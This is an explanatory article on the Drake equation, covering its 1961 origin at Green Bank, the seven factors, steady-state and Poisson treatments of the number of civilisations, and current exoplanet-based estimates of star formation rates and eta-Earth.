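# The Drake Equation: Its Factors, Its Purpose and the Versions That Bound the Number of Civilisations

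## Origin, purpose and the seven factors

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many detectable civilisations the Milky Way contains at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions (the share of stars with planets, the share of suitable planets on which life arises, and so on) and by the length of time a civilisation stays detectable. "Civilisation" here means a species whose technology could in principle be detected from another star. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote the equation in 1961 as the agenda for a small meeting, and it now appears in most astronomy textbooks. Astronomers can measure the first few factors, but the Earth is the only example for the later ones. There is no example for the last factor, because our own civilisation has not yet ended or gone silent.

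### Project Ozma and the Green Bank meeting

In 1959 Drake was working at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, which had just put up a radio telescope 85 feet (26 metres) across. Drake recalled in *Project Ozma* (1986) calculating that the telescope could detect the strongest radio signals then leaving the Earth from ten or twenty light-years away, a range that included the nearest Sun-like stars. He brought this up over lunch, and the observatory's director, Otto Struve, who had long believed that a great many stars had planets, told him to go ahead with a search. The project went ahead without a proposal or a committee. The equipment cost about $2,000, and Drake made sure it could also be used for ordinary astronomy, since the young observatory feared criticism.

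The search, which Drake named Project Ozma after a princess in the Oz books, began in April 1960. He observed two stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, for about 200 hours. On the first day, within a minute of turning to Epsilon Eridani, he and his colleagues heard a pulsing noise strong enough to drive the recorder's needles off the scale. It stopped after a few minutes. When it came back about ten days later, a small horn antenna stuck out of the window picked it up just as strongly as the big dish, so it was interference, probably from an aircraft. They found no other signal.

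Ozma nevertheless got a lot of press attention. In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake told his daughter, the science journalist Nadia Drake, that the coverage was more than the project deserved, and he credited it with bringing in the National Academy of Sciences. J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer on the Academy's Space Science Board, wanted a meeting on whether such searches had any chance of success. *The Origin of the Drake Equation* (2010) describes a telephone call from Pearman, whom Drake had never met, in the summer of 1961. They listed every scientist they knew who was thinking about the subject and got to ten, counting themselves. The call seems to have come some months earlier than Drake remembered, because the geneticist Joshua Lederberg was already writing to Pearman about topics and guests on 11 April, and had by then seen a March letter from Drake. Lederberg (1961) hoped that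 the session would provoke some new looks at the questions, but expected that "very little will be settled by it".

The meeting opened at Green Bank on 1 November 1961. According to Kellermann (2023), in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, the participants were to consider under what conditions we could observe intelligent radio transmissions, whether it was worth looking with existing equipment, and what observations would make a negative result interesting. Struve hosted, and the guests included the physicist Philip Morrison, who with Giuseppe Cocconi had published an argument for such searches in *Nature* in 1959; Carl Sagan, then a young astronomer with an interest in biology; the chemist Melvin Calvin, who learned during the meeting that he had won the Nobel Prize; and John Lilly, a neuroscientist who was trying to communicate with dolphins.

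Drake had to set the agenda. He listed what one would need to know to discover life in space, then tried to rank the points, but each seemed as important as the others. He then noticed that multiplying them together gave the number of civilisations to be found. This product, a single line on a blackboard, became the agenda, which Drake described in *Reflections on the Equation* (2013) as "seven topics, seven sessions".

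### The seven factors

The line was:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way at one time, our own included. "Expected" has its statistical sense, an average over many imagined reruns of the same history, so N can be a fraction well below one. The seven factors on the right are these:

- R* is the average rate at which stars form in the Milky Way, in stars per year. Drake had "good suns" in mind, stars that shine steadily for long enough for a technological species to evolve, which rules out only the few very massive ones.
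- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets. Like the other fractions it has no unit.
- ne is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets. Since it is a count per star, it can be larger than one. Drake at first left moons out and later thought that they should probably go in.
- fl is the fraction of those suitable planets on which life actually arises.
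- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which an intelligent species evolves.
- fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which some species becomes capable of communicating across interstellar distances. Dolphins may be intelligent, to use Drake's example, but they could never develop the technology.
- L is the average time, in years, for which such a civilisation remains detectable.

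Each fraction is conditional on the step before it. If intelligence evolves on half of all planets that have life, fi is 0.5 however rare life is, because only fl accounts for that rarity. The years in R* and L cancel, so the result is a plain number.

L is the longevity of whatever gives off the signal, as Jill Tarter, a pioneer of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), points out in Nadia Drake's article *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* (2021). People often misread it as the time for which a civilisation survives. A beacon could far outlast its builders, and a thriving society could become undetectable. Frank Drake thought that ours had begun to do so as cable replaced powerful television transmitters.

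Drake regarded his topics as "utterly independent", but Sagan was less sure. *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963) gives the equation in nearly the same form and credits it mainly to Drake. Sagan remarked there that L may depend on N, because a civilisation with many neighbours has more reason to go on communicating.

### The guesses of 1961

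Of the seven factors, astronomers in 1961 had a fairly accurate value for one, the rate of star formation. For the rest the participants fell back on what Drake called "subjective probabilities" or, less politely, "informed guesses". Accounts of the meeting usually give these:

| Factor | Lowest guess | Highest guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R* (stars per year) | 1 | 1 |
| fp | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ne | 1 | 5 |
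| fl | 1 | 1 |
| fi | 1 | 1 |
| fc | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| L (years) | 1,000 | 100 million |
| N | 20 | 50 million |

With the lowest guesses, the first six factors multiply to 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02 civilisations a year, and multiplying by the seventh, 1,000 years, gives 20 civilisations. With the highest guesses, the first six multiply to 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.5 a year, which over 100 million years gives 50 million civilisations.

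These figures are less authoritative than they look in a table. The SETI Institute, a Californian research organisation with which Drake was long associated, says that the meeting produced no "official" estimates. Sagan, who attended, published a rather different set within two years: ten stars a year, one-tenth each for fi and fc, and 1 for every other factor before L, which makes N one-tenth of L.

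Billings (2013), in *Five Billion Years of Solitude*, recounts some of the reasoning behind the guesses. Morrison approached fc through human history. Early civilisations in China, the Middle East and the Americas had arisen separately and developed along similar lines, which suggested that technological societies might be a common outcome. But China had printing, gunpowder and the compass centuries before Europe did, and no industrial revolution followed. The group settled on a value between one-tenth and one-fifth. On intelligence, Lilly spent much of the first day discussing his dolphins, their large brains and what he took for signs of language. If he was right, intelligence had evolved on Earth more than once. The participants were so taken with this that they named themselves the Order of the Dolphin, but Wenz reports in *The Order of the Dolphin* that Drake later judged the work "poor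 science".

People remember the meeting for a simpler formula, N ≈ L. Drake recalled that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, so the number of civilisations would be about the same as a civilisation's lifetime in years. The figures in the table give a lower product, between 0.02 and 0.5. But the participants had reason not to care much about the difference, because L was far more uncertain. Its range spans a factor of 100,000, compared with 25 for the product of the other six factors.

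The argument was about L, the average time a civilisation remains detectable. Morrison, who had worked on the atomic bomb, feared that societies become visible to the rest of the Galaxy at about the time they become able to destroy themselves. He estimated that if the average civilisation lasted ten years, there would probably be only one in the Galaxy at any time. Sagan answered that some might survive that danger and last for hundreds of millions of years or more. Drake guessed that L was 10,000 years, which gave about 10,000 civilisations. At the end, Struve toasted the value of L with champagne and hoped that it would prove to be a very large number.

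The shortcut depends on the two entries of exactly 1 in the middle of the table, which assume that life arises on every suitable planet and that intelligence always follows. Nobody in 1961 had evidence for either assumption. If life arises on one suitable planet in a million and the other values stay the same, N ranges from 0.00002 to 50, and it is no longer obvious that L is the factor that matters most.

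### What the equation is for

The Drake equation was first used as the agenda for a three-day meeting. It is still used as a list of what we would have to find out to estimate the number of civilisations, and the SETI Institute can link each of its research programmes to one of the terms.

The equation is also used in arguments over whether to search at all. The SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation* points out that if N is close to zero, there is little point in giving telescope time to a search. If N is large, the equation helps to estimate how many stars to search. Drake's estimate of 10,000 civilisations among perhaps 100 billion stars gives one for every 10 million stars, and he concluded that a realistic search has to cover about 10 million, whereas Ozma had covered two. Drake admitted that this reasoning is circular, because the estimate is supposed to tell funders how much searching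 success will take, but we cannot pin down L until a search has succeeded.

Critics have long complained that the equation can give almost any answer. The historian Steven Dick wrote that perhaps no one had ever before devised an equation "yielding values differing by eight orders of magnitude", or a factor of a hundred million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, quote him as typical of this worry. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, examines each factor and concludes that neither the equation nor his proposed replacement can solve for N. He says that much of what was unknowable in 1961 remains so. Drake himself knew from the start that, because all the factors carry equal weight, the answer could be only as good as the factor we know least about.

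The usual reply is Tarter's, that the equation is "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". *Searching for a standard Drake equation* (2019) likewise treats it as a heuristic that aids thinking but yields no valid estimate of N. The astronomer Jason Wright complains that people attack the whole of SETI by attacking the equation, when Drake never meant it to be precise.

That defence is mostly right, but it makes Drake's aims a little too modest. He wrote in 2013 that the goal was to estimate how many detectable civilisations there are, so that searchers could see what they were up against. He also rejected the charge of speculation, on the ground that everything in the equation has happened at least once. This is true, and it proves that none of the factors is zero. The main difficulty is estimating how far above zero they are, and one example is not enough to do that.

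So the critics are right to reject any single value of N presented as a finding, but they have only a weak case against the list of factors. Splitting the problem up shows where new evidence would matter, and some has since arrived. Dick himself told National Geographic (2014) that there was no data on fp in 1961, and it is now close to one.

### The Fermi paradox, and two different questions

If N is large and the Galaxy holds many civilisations, some of them should be millions of years older than ours. Even with slow ships, one of those would have had time to spread across the Galaxy, or at least to leave traces that we could notice, but we have noticed none. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and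 the Fermi paradox*, traces the story to a 1985 report by Eric Jones, and adds that the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had found the problem in 1933 and that Michael Hart found it independently in 1975. The Fermi observation is the fact behind the paradox, that nobody has detected any civilisation but our own. This was still true in August 2026, after more than 65 years of searching, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The observation is a paradox only for someone who has good reason to think that N is large.

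The literature on the equation addresses two questions that are easily confused. Drake asked how many civilisations exist now. The other question is whether any besides ours has ever existed. L is not needed to answer it, because a civilisation that fell silent two billion years ago counts as much as one that is transmitting today. The two answers can differ greatly. On Sagan's figures, a new civilisation appears about once every ten years. If each lasted only ten years, N would be about one, the bleak case that Morrison had raised at Green Bank. Yet a billion civilisations would have appeared over the ten billion years that Sagan took as the age of the Galaxy.

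## How the product gives a number

Sagan's figure of one new civilisation every ten years comes from multiplying the first six factors and leaving out L. That product has a meaning of its own. R* is in stars per year and none of the other five factors involves time, so what is left is a number of new civilisations per year. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, call it the birth rate. The equation then has just two terms:

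N = birth rate × L

### From births to a number alive

Suppose a new civilisation appears once every 1,000 years on average, and each stays detectable for exactly 10,000 years. Those detectable today appeared within the last 10,000 years, because older ones are no longer detectable. About ten appeared in that time, so N is about 10. The Galaxy would have this birth rate if it produced 0.1 suitable planets a year, the optimistic figure in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, and if one in a hundred of those planets produced a civilisation. This fraction is the biotechnical probability, the product of fl, fi and fc.

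Prantzos gets the same result by balancing gains against losses, as physicists do for radioactive decay. N grows by the birth rate B and shrinks by N/L each year, so

dN/dt = B − N/L

and N stops changing when N = B × L. In the example, births add 0.001 civilisations a year. If N were 5, only 0.0005 a year would be lost and N would rise. If N were 20, the loss would be 0.002 a year and N would fall. It settles at 10 from either side, and this is the steady state. A Galaxy that starts out empty gets 63% of the way there after one lifetime and 95% after three.

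The lifetimes need not be equal. *Demography of galactic technosignatures* (2020) derives the equation by counting, for each possible lifetime, the civilisations born recently enough to still exist, then averaging over the lifetimes. If half of all civilisations last 1,000 years and half last 19,000, the mean is still 10,000. The one civilisation born in the last 1,000 years still exists. Of the 18 born between 1,000 and 19,000 years ago, the nine long-lived ones survive, so the total is again 10.

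The mean has to cover every civilisation ever born, not just those alive today. In this example, 95% of the civilisations alive at any moment are long-lived, and the mean lifetime of all those alive is 18,100 years. Using that figure for L would give N = 18.

In queueing theory, the same result is called Little's law. The average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each one stays. If two customers a minute enter a shop and stay for 15 minutes on average, there are 30 customers in the shop on average. John Little published his proof in 1961, the year of the Green Bank meeting. *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake Equation* (2021) credits Brian Tung, who wrote about the law on his astronomy website, with showing that Drake's equation is a special case of it. The law also gives the average time between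 the births of civilisations, L/N, which helps to explain an N below one. If N is 0.01 and L is 10,000 years, a civilisation appears about once in a million years, and the Galaxy has no civilisations about 99% of the time.

Kipping and Lewis like the two-term version because nobody can dispute it. Civilisations do sometimes appear, since we are one, so there must be some birth rate, even if nobody has listed all the steps involved. They concede that this version would be less useful for organising a conference. It also doesn't help us estimate the birth rate, which is why the longer list of factors is still used.

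### Starting from the number of stars

Some authors begin with the number of stars in the Galaxy, N*, instead of the rate at which they form. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, describe this alternative, in which a fraction fL takes the place of L:

N = N* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

Here fL is the share of the Galaxy's history for which a civilisation lasts, or L divided by the Galaxy's age. If the Galaxy is 10 billion years old and L is 10,000 years, fL is one in a million. With 100 billion stars, N* × fL is then 100,000. In the original form, R* × L is also 100,000 when R* is 10 stars a year.

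The two forms agree here because 10 stars a year is the average over the Galaxy's history, 100 billion stars divided by 10 billion years. Prantzos puts the present rate at about 4 a year. With that value the original form gives 40,000, and the two no longer match. Stars that have already burnt out cause a smaller mismatch, since R* includes them and a count of today's stars does not. In *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, Ćirković (2004) finds the star-count form attractive because astronomers can measure the number of stars and the age of the Galaxy more directly than the average rate of star formation. But he thinks it also exposes the equation's main weakness, the assumption that civilisations have been equally likely to appear throughout the Galaxy's history.

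### When conditions change

Our civilisation appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Sun formed. If that delay is typical, the civilisations appearing now belong to stars that formed 4.5 billion years ago, so R* should be the star formation rate at that time. Prantzos argues that using today's rate instead makes little difference in the Milky Way, which has formed stars at a fairly steady pace for billions of years. But an elliptical galaxy formed practically all its stars in the first couple of billion years, and its rate today is close to zero. Using today's rate there would give an N close to zero, even if civilisations were still emerging around the old stars.

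The fractions may also change over time. Ćirković imagined a Galaxy 12 billion years old in which violent events such as gamma-ray bursts held back complex life for the first 11 billion. During that period fl was one in a million, and since then it has been 0.9. The average over the Galaxy's history is 0.075 (Ćirković has 0.072, apparently a slip). But the example assumes that technology follows quickly once conditions improve, so today's civilisations all arose under the recent conditions and the right value is 0.9. With his other values and an L of 100,000 years, using the average gives about 4 civilisations instead of the correct 45.

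Balbi (2017), in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability*, found a much larger discrepancy. If a million civilisations have appeared within 1,000 light-years of us over the past 10 billion years, one has appeared every 10,000 years on average. By the Drake equation, they must then last about 10,000 years for us to expect one detectable neighbour. Balbi simulated ten million civilisations for each of several spreads of birth dates, calculated what share we could detect, and applied those shares to the hypothetical million. The required lifetime ranged from 1,000 to 100 million years, depending on how recently most of the civilisations had appeared.

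Balbi concludes that nothing justifies the steady state that Little's law requires. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, also list this assumption among the formula's limitations, because the number of civilisations is more naturally a function of time. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, reasonably suggests looking only at the last 100 million years or less, when the Galaxy has hardly changed and the birth rate has therefore been roughly constant. The steady state is then a good approximation if civilisations last for much less than 100 million years and the birth rate used is the recent one. Balbi's discrepancy arises when someone divides the total number of civilisations by the age of the Galaxy and uses the result as the current birth rate.

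Kipping's answer fails for very long lifetimes. With one birth every 1,000 years and an L of 100 billion years, the equation gives 100 million civilisations. But the Galaxy is 10 billion years old, so only 10 million could exist today even if births began when it formed and no civilisation has died. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord cap L at 10 billion years because a longer lifetime could not add to the number that exist today.

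Kipping and Lewis point out that with a large enough L, the equation would give more civilisations than there are stars. They correct this with an idea from ecology, that every environment has a carrying capacity. They divide the Galaxy into "seats", which may be planets or stars, and let a new civilisation arise only in an empty one. If r is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat, the occupied share in a steady state is r/(1 + r). When r is small, this is almost exactly r, as in the Drake equation, so the correction is negligible unless civilisations occupy a sizeable share of the seats. At r = 1 half of the seats are taken, and at r = 15 about 94%, but the share never exceeds 100%.

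### When factors vary together

Multiplying averages can give the wrong result even in a Galaxy that never changes. The average of a product equals the product of the averages when the quantities vary independently, a condition Kipping mentions in a footnote, but generally not when they rise and fall together.

Suppose that one suitable planet in a hundred is especially favourable. On these planets life arises half the time, and where it has arisen it leads to intelligence half the time. On all the others both chances are practically zero. A quarter of the favourable planets therefore produce intelligence, which is one in 400 of all suitable planets. But someone who averages each chance over all suitable planets gets 0.005 for both, and multiplying them gives one in 40,000, which is too low by a factor of 100. Drake defined fi as the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence,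 so here it is 0.5, and the product is 0.005 × 0.5, or one in 400. The mistake is easy to make when an astronomer estimates one factor and a biologist the next, each with a different set of planets in mind.

Calculating the product separately for each kind of planet and adding the results is safer, as Baak and Snoek suggest. *Demography of galactic technosignatures* treats transmitters this way, with a separate birth rate and mean lifetime for each type.

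A civilisation's lifetime may also be correlated with the distance at which it can be detected. *Lifetime Distributions in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) models civilisations that appear at random times and places in a flat disc, each with its own lifetime and detection range. At a given birth rate, the mean lifetime determines the expected number of active civilisations, as in the Drake equation. To find out what else it determines, Tsumura compared two simulated populations. Both had the same wide distribution of lifetimes, with a standard deviation equal to the mean, and the same average area over which others could detect a civilisation.

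In one population every civilisation had the same range, and scatter in lifetimes alone did not change the number detectable at any one time. In the other, range was proportional to lifetime, and the number detectable at one time was 3.1 times as high. The density at which civilisations within range of each other begin to form one large network fell by about 80%. Tsumura also considered civilisations that pass messages on. In a model of the Galactic disc, the distance from the centre at which such messages reach half of all civilisations grew by about 4 kiloparsecs, or 13,000 light-years.

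The increase occurs because the number of civilisations in range depends on the average of lifetime times area, rather than on average lifetime times average area. If range is proportional to lifetime, area grows with the square of lifetime, and the few long-lived civilisations, which are already over-represented among those alive at any one time, are also the easiest to detect. Even with the two lifetimes used earlier, 1,000 and 19,000 years, the number in range would be 1.9 times the figure obtained by multiplying the two averages. Nobody knows whether long-lived civilisations are detectable from further away. If they are, a searcher's chances of detecting a civilisation could be very different in two galaxies with the same birth rate and the same L, and so the same N.

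### The expected number and the actual count

Even in a steady state, where N is constant, the actual number of civilisations varies. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011) wrote *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* partly because the equation gives no estimate of error. The paper treats the appearance of civilisations as a random process. Kipping added random deaths, with a constant yearly risk of collapse, and showed that the count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean N, the standard distribution for the number of rare, independent events. If N is 10, the actual count is between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time.

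Suppose the Galaxy has M sites, each with the same small chance p of hosting a civilisation now, so that N = M × p. Each site has a 1 − p chance of being empty, so if the sites are independent, the chance that the whole Galaxy is empty is (1 − p)^M. When M is large and p is small, this is very close to e^(−N), where e is about 2.718. For example, with 100 sites and a 1% chance at each, the exact chance of an empty Galaxy is 36.6%, and e^(−N) gives 36.8%.

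| N | No civilisation | Exactly one | Two or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.9% |

When N = 1, having no civilisations is just as likely as having exactly one, and there is about a one-in-four chance of more than one.

The formula depends heavily on the sites being independent. If each civilisation that arises independently founds nine others, N = 1 means an average of 0.1 independent origins, and the chance of an empty Galaxy is 90% instead of 37%. The formula also requires a known value of N. If N is uncertain, e^(−N) has to be averaged over all the values N might have, which can give a very different answer from using a single best guess. These odds are for a galaxy about which we know nothing else. We know that the Milky Way contains at least one civilisation,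 and how to allow for that is disputed.

### Three meanings of "bound"

Because N cannot be determined, many authors try to bound it or one of its factors. They use "bound" to mean three different things.

A threshold, which Baak and Snoek call a "pessimism line", is the value of an unknown factor below which we would probably be alone. With 0.1 suitable planets a year and an L of 10,000 years, N drops below 1 if fewer than one suitable planet in 1,000 ever produces a civilisation. The threshold for the biotechnical probability is then one in 1,000, whether the true probability is one in two or one in a trillion.

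A lower limit is a value below which something we have observed would be very unlikely. Baak and Snoek use humanity's existence as their observation and put the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe above 0.051. At any lower value, the chance of even one civilisation existing would be less than 5%.

An upper limit is a value above which the observed result would be very unlikely. Here that result is usually a search that found nothing. *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura, 2026) considers an ideal search that would detect every transmitter within range. If it found none, the upper limit on the expected number in range would be 3.0, because at that value the chance of finding none is e^(−3), or about 5%. Tsumura calls this limit a benchmark, since no actual search has been so complete.

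## Stars and habitable planets

The first three factors, R*, fp and ne, multiply to give the number of suitable planets that form in the Galaxy each year. Astronomers now know R* to within about a factor of two and have good reason to think fp is close to 1. Their estimates of ne still differ by a factor of ten, partly because they disagree about which planets to count.

### R*: how many stars form each year

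Astronomers usually express the star formation rate as a mass per year. *The Star Formation Rate of the Milky Way as seen by Herschel* (2022) estimates the Milky Way's rate at 2.0 ± 0.7 solar masses a year and reports that various methods give between 1.5 and 2.5. *The SAMI Galaxy Survey* (2024) combines 12 earlier studies, weighting the more precise ones more heavily, and gives 1.78 ± 0.36.

The Drake equation uses the number of new stars a year rather than their total mass. Small stars far outnumber large ones, so astronomers usually take the average mass of a new star to be half that of the Sun. Two solar masses a year therefore make 2 / 0.5 = 4 stars a year, the figure Prantzos used. The error bar of 0.7 solar masses a year gives a range of 2.6 to 5.4 stars a year.

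Some of these stars may not be suitable. Drake's phrase "good suns" rules out only very massive stars, but astronomers in 1961 were thinking of stars like the Sun, such as the two that Ozma observed. They had doubts about red dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up most of the Galaxy's stars. A red dwarf is so faint that a planet must orbit very close to it to stay warm. The astronomer Su-Shu Huang, who attended the Green Bank meeting, had argued in 1959 that this warm region was so narrow that it was unlikely to contain a planet. A planet that close would also probably keep one side permanently facing its star, and astronomers still don't know whether such a planet can be habitable. *Exoplanets beyond the Conservative Habitable Zone* (2025) takes G dwarfs, the Sun's own class, to be 7% of all stars. If only G dwarfs are suitable, R* falls from 4 to about 0.3.

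### fp: how many stars have planets

Astronomers had confirmed 6,354 planets around other stars by August 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Transit Searches for Habitable-Zone Exoplanets with Artificial Intelligence*). They found most of them by watching for transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. The fraction of light blocked is the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, which is 84 parts per million for the Earth and the Sun. The method works best for large planets on small orbits, which block more light and transit more often. It misses every planet whose orbit is tilted so that it never passes between its star and us.

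Radial velocity measurements can detect planets that don't transit their stars. A planet pulls its star around in a small circle, and the star's light shifts slightly towards blue as the star approaches us and towards red as it recedes. The size of the shift gives only a minimum mass for the planet, because we usually don't know how the orbit is tilted. The Earth moves the Sun at only about 10 centimetres a second, while the surfaces of Sun-like stars churn at around a metre a second, so this method too has mainly found planets that are heavy or close to their stars.

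Microlensing can find planets on wider orbits. When one star passes almost exactly in front of another, its gravity focuses the light of the background star, which seems to brighten for some months. A planet around the nearer star can add a short bump in brightness. Zang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Microlensing events indicate that super-Earth exoplanets are common in Jupiter-like orbits*, describe a bump that lasted about two days and raised the brightness by 9%. The most likely cause was a planet of about 1.3 Earth masses, further from its star than Saturn is from the Sun. Using a sample of 63 planets and correcting for those their survey would have missed, they estimated that there are about 0.35 super-Earths (here, planets of up to about ten Earth masses) per star on Jupiter-like orbits for each factor of ten in distance from the star.

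Each method can detect only some kinds of planet, and each finds many. *TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley* (Gillis, Cloutier and Pass, 2026) reports an average of 1.10 ± 0.16 planets per star across 8,134 small red dwarfs, counting only planets larger than the Earth with orbits shorter than 30 days. This average does not prove that every star has a planet, since a third of the stars could have three or four each. But the survey could not detect small planets or those far from their stars, and microlensing shows that planets far from their stars are common too. A star without planets would have to lack every kind, so astronomers put fp near 1, although no method can establish that a particular star has none.

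### ne: counting planets that Kepler mostly missed

The most important rate for ne is η⊕, or "eta-Earth", the average number of rocky habitable-zone planets per Sun-like star. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, think the Drake equation probably inspired it. Because ne is an average over stars with planets and η⊕ is an average over all stars, η⊕ corresponds to fp × ne. With fp near 1, ne and η⊕ are nearly equal.

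Most estimates rely on NASA's Kepler space telescope, which watched more than 150,000 stars for transits between 2009 and 2013. Researchers start with the planets Kepler found and correct for those it missed. Suppose it found five Earth-like planets among 100,000 stars. About one in 200 planets on an orbit like the Earth's is lined up so that we see it transit, so the five represent 1,000. If the software detects one in ten of the transiting planets, the five represent 10,000, or 0.1 per star. The Kepler team measured the software's success rate by adding artificial transits to the real data and counting how many it recovered.

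The Kepler team also had to remove false alarms. The telescope's electronics were sensitive to temperature changes that repeated with its 372.5-day orbit around the Sun, so Kepler recorded many false signals near the orbital period of an Earth-like planet. To find out how many were slipping through, the team turned the brightness records upside down, which made real transits undetectable, and in another test put the seasons of data in a different order. Any signal the software still detected was a false alarm. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which this correction lowered η⊕ from 0.30 to 0.13.

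The last step is the weakest because it relies on extrapolation. Kepler collected data over 1,420 days and needed three transits for a detection, so it could not detect any planet with a period longer than 710 days. The habitable zones of many Sun-like stars extend beyond that. Even at shorter periods, Kepler found very few small planets, and the Kepler team's 2021 analysis had nine candidates of 0.5 to 1.5 Earth radii in the habitable zone. Astronomers therefore fit a formula to the more plentiful detections of planets that are larger or closer to their stars, and extend it to Earth-size planets on year-long orbits.

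A few uncertain detections can greatly change the estimate of η⊕. When Bryson and colleagues removed one candidate at the edge of the data, their estimate fell by half, and removing two lowered it by a factor of three. The choice of planets to extrapolate from matters even more. Many small planets close to their stars are probably the cores of larger ones whose atmospheres the star has stripped away. This stripping happens much less at the Earth's distance, and leaving these planets out of the extrapolation lowered one estimate by a factor of four to eight.

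Kepler was supposed to avoid this problem by detecting tens of Earth-like planets directly. But most Sun-like stars turned out to flicker more than the Sun, so the team needed about eight years of data instead of four. By 2013, two of the four wheels that kept the telescope steady had failed, and the telescope could no longer stay pointed at the same stars.

### The current estimates

In *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity*, Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues (2026) corrected for stars that look single but have a companion. The companion's light makes a transit shallower, so Kepler was less sensitive to small planets than people had assumed. They photographed 198 of Kepler's stars with a sharper telescope and found that 20% had a companion Kepler could not have separated. Since their search would have missed some companions too, they repeated the calculation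 assuming that 45% of stars had one, which is probably too high.

Red dwarfs need their own estimates. Fernandes and colleagues review three based on Kepler data, from 2015, 2020 and 2023. The 2015 estimate is the least reliable, because better measurements later showed that many of its stars were larger than red dwarfs.

The table gives the number of planets per star, with error ranges in brackets. The narrow and wide zones are the two usual definitions of the habitable zone.

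| Stars | Estimate | Narrow zone | Wide zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun-like | Kepler team 2021, lower case | 0.37 (0.16–0.85) | 0.58 (0.25–1.31) |
| Sun-like | Kepler team 2021, higher case | 0.60 (0.24–1.50) | 0.88 (0.37–2.16) |
| Sun-like | Bergsten and colleagues, no companions | 0.084 (0.052–0.106) | 0.133 (0.085–0.167) |
| Sun-like | Bergsten and colleagues, 20% with companions | 0.099 (0.060–0.127) | 0.157 (0.098–0.199) |
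| Sun-like | Bergsten and colleagues, 45% with companions | 0.123 (0.075–0.158) | 0.194 (0.122–0.247) |
| Red dwarfs | Kepler, 2015 | 0.16 (0.09–0.33) | 0.24 (0.16–0.42) |
| Red dwarfs | Kepler, 2020 | 0.33 (0.21–0.43) | – |
| Red dwarfs | Kepler, 2023 | 0.09 (0.01–0.27) | – |

The two cases from 2021 rest on opposite assumptions about how many planets Kepler missed at periods beyond 500 days, where nobody had measured its success rate. Radial velocity surveys provide a separate check for the larger red dwarfs, and *Exoplanet Detection Techniques* (2026) summarises their result as about 0.2 or less.

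For Sun-like stars, the newest estimates are several times lower than those of 2021, although both used Kepler's final catalogue. In the narrow habitable zone, their error bars don't overlap. Bryson and colleagues warn that error bars usually leave out the bias from extrapolating the wrong formula, which could help explain the disagreement. Bergsten and colleagues' small error bars therefore don't show that the question is nearly settled. In *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation of 187 Kepler Habitable-Zone Planets*, Al Zaman, Crossfield and colleagues (2026) report that published values for Sun-like stars range from less than 0.1 to 1, and that nobody has yet found a true twin of the Earth around such a star.

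New detections would help more than new formulas. Europe's PLATO telescope, which had not launched by August 2026, should find about a dozen small habitable-zone planets around Sun-like stars. But the basic plan is to watch each of two fields for two years, so it would miss the longest orbits, as Kepler did.

### What counts as habitable

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The habitable zone is the range of distances at which a rocky planet could keep liquid water on its surface, but its estimated edges depend on the climate model used. For the Solar System, an influential 1993 model put them at 0.95 and 1.37 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A 2013 revision moved them to 0.99 and 1.70, which puts the Earth barely inside the zone and adds Mars. Another 2013 study used a range of 0.5 to 2, which also includes Venus. By distance alone, the Solar System has one, two or three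 habitable-zone planets, depending on the definition.

The usual wide zone instead assumes that Venus once had liquid water, which sets its inner edge, and that early Mars did too, which sets its outer edge. In Bergsten and colleagues' results, using this zone rather than the narrow one raises η⊕ by nearly 60%.

Estimates of η⊕ also depend on the minimum planet size. The 2021 analysis includes planets down to 0.5 Earth radii, about the size of Mars, while Bergsten and colleagues include only those of at least 0.7. In one study of Kepler data, lowering the minimum from 0.75 to 0.5 Earth radii more than doubled η⊕. The difference in minimum size therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between the two sets of estimates.

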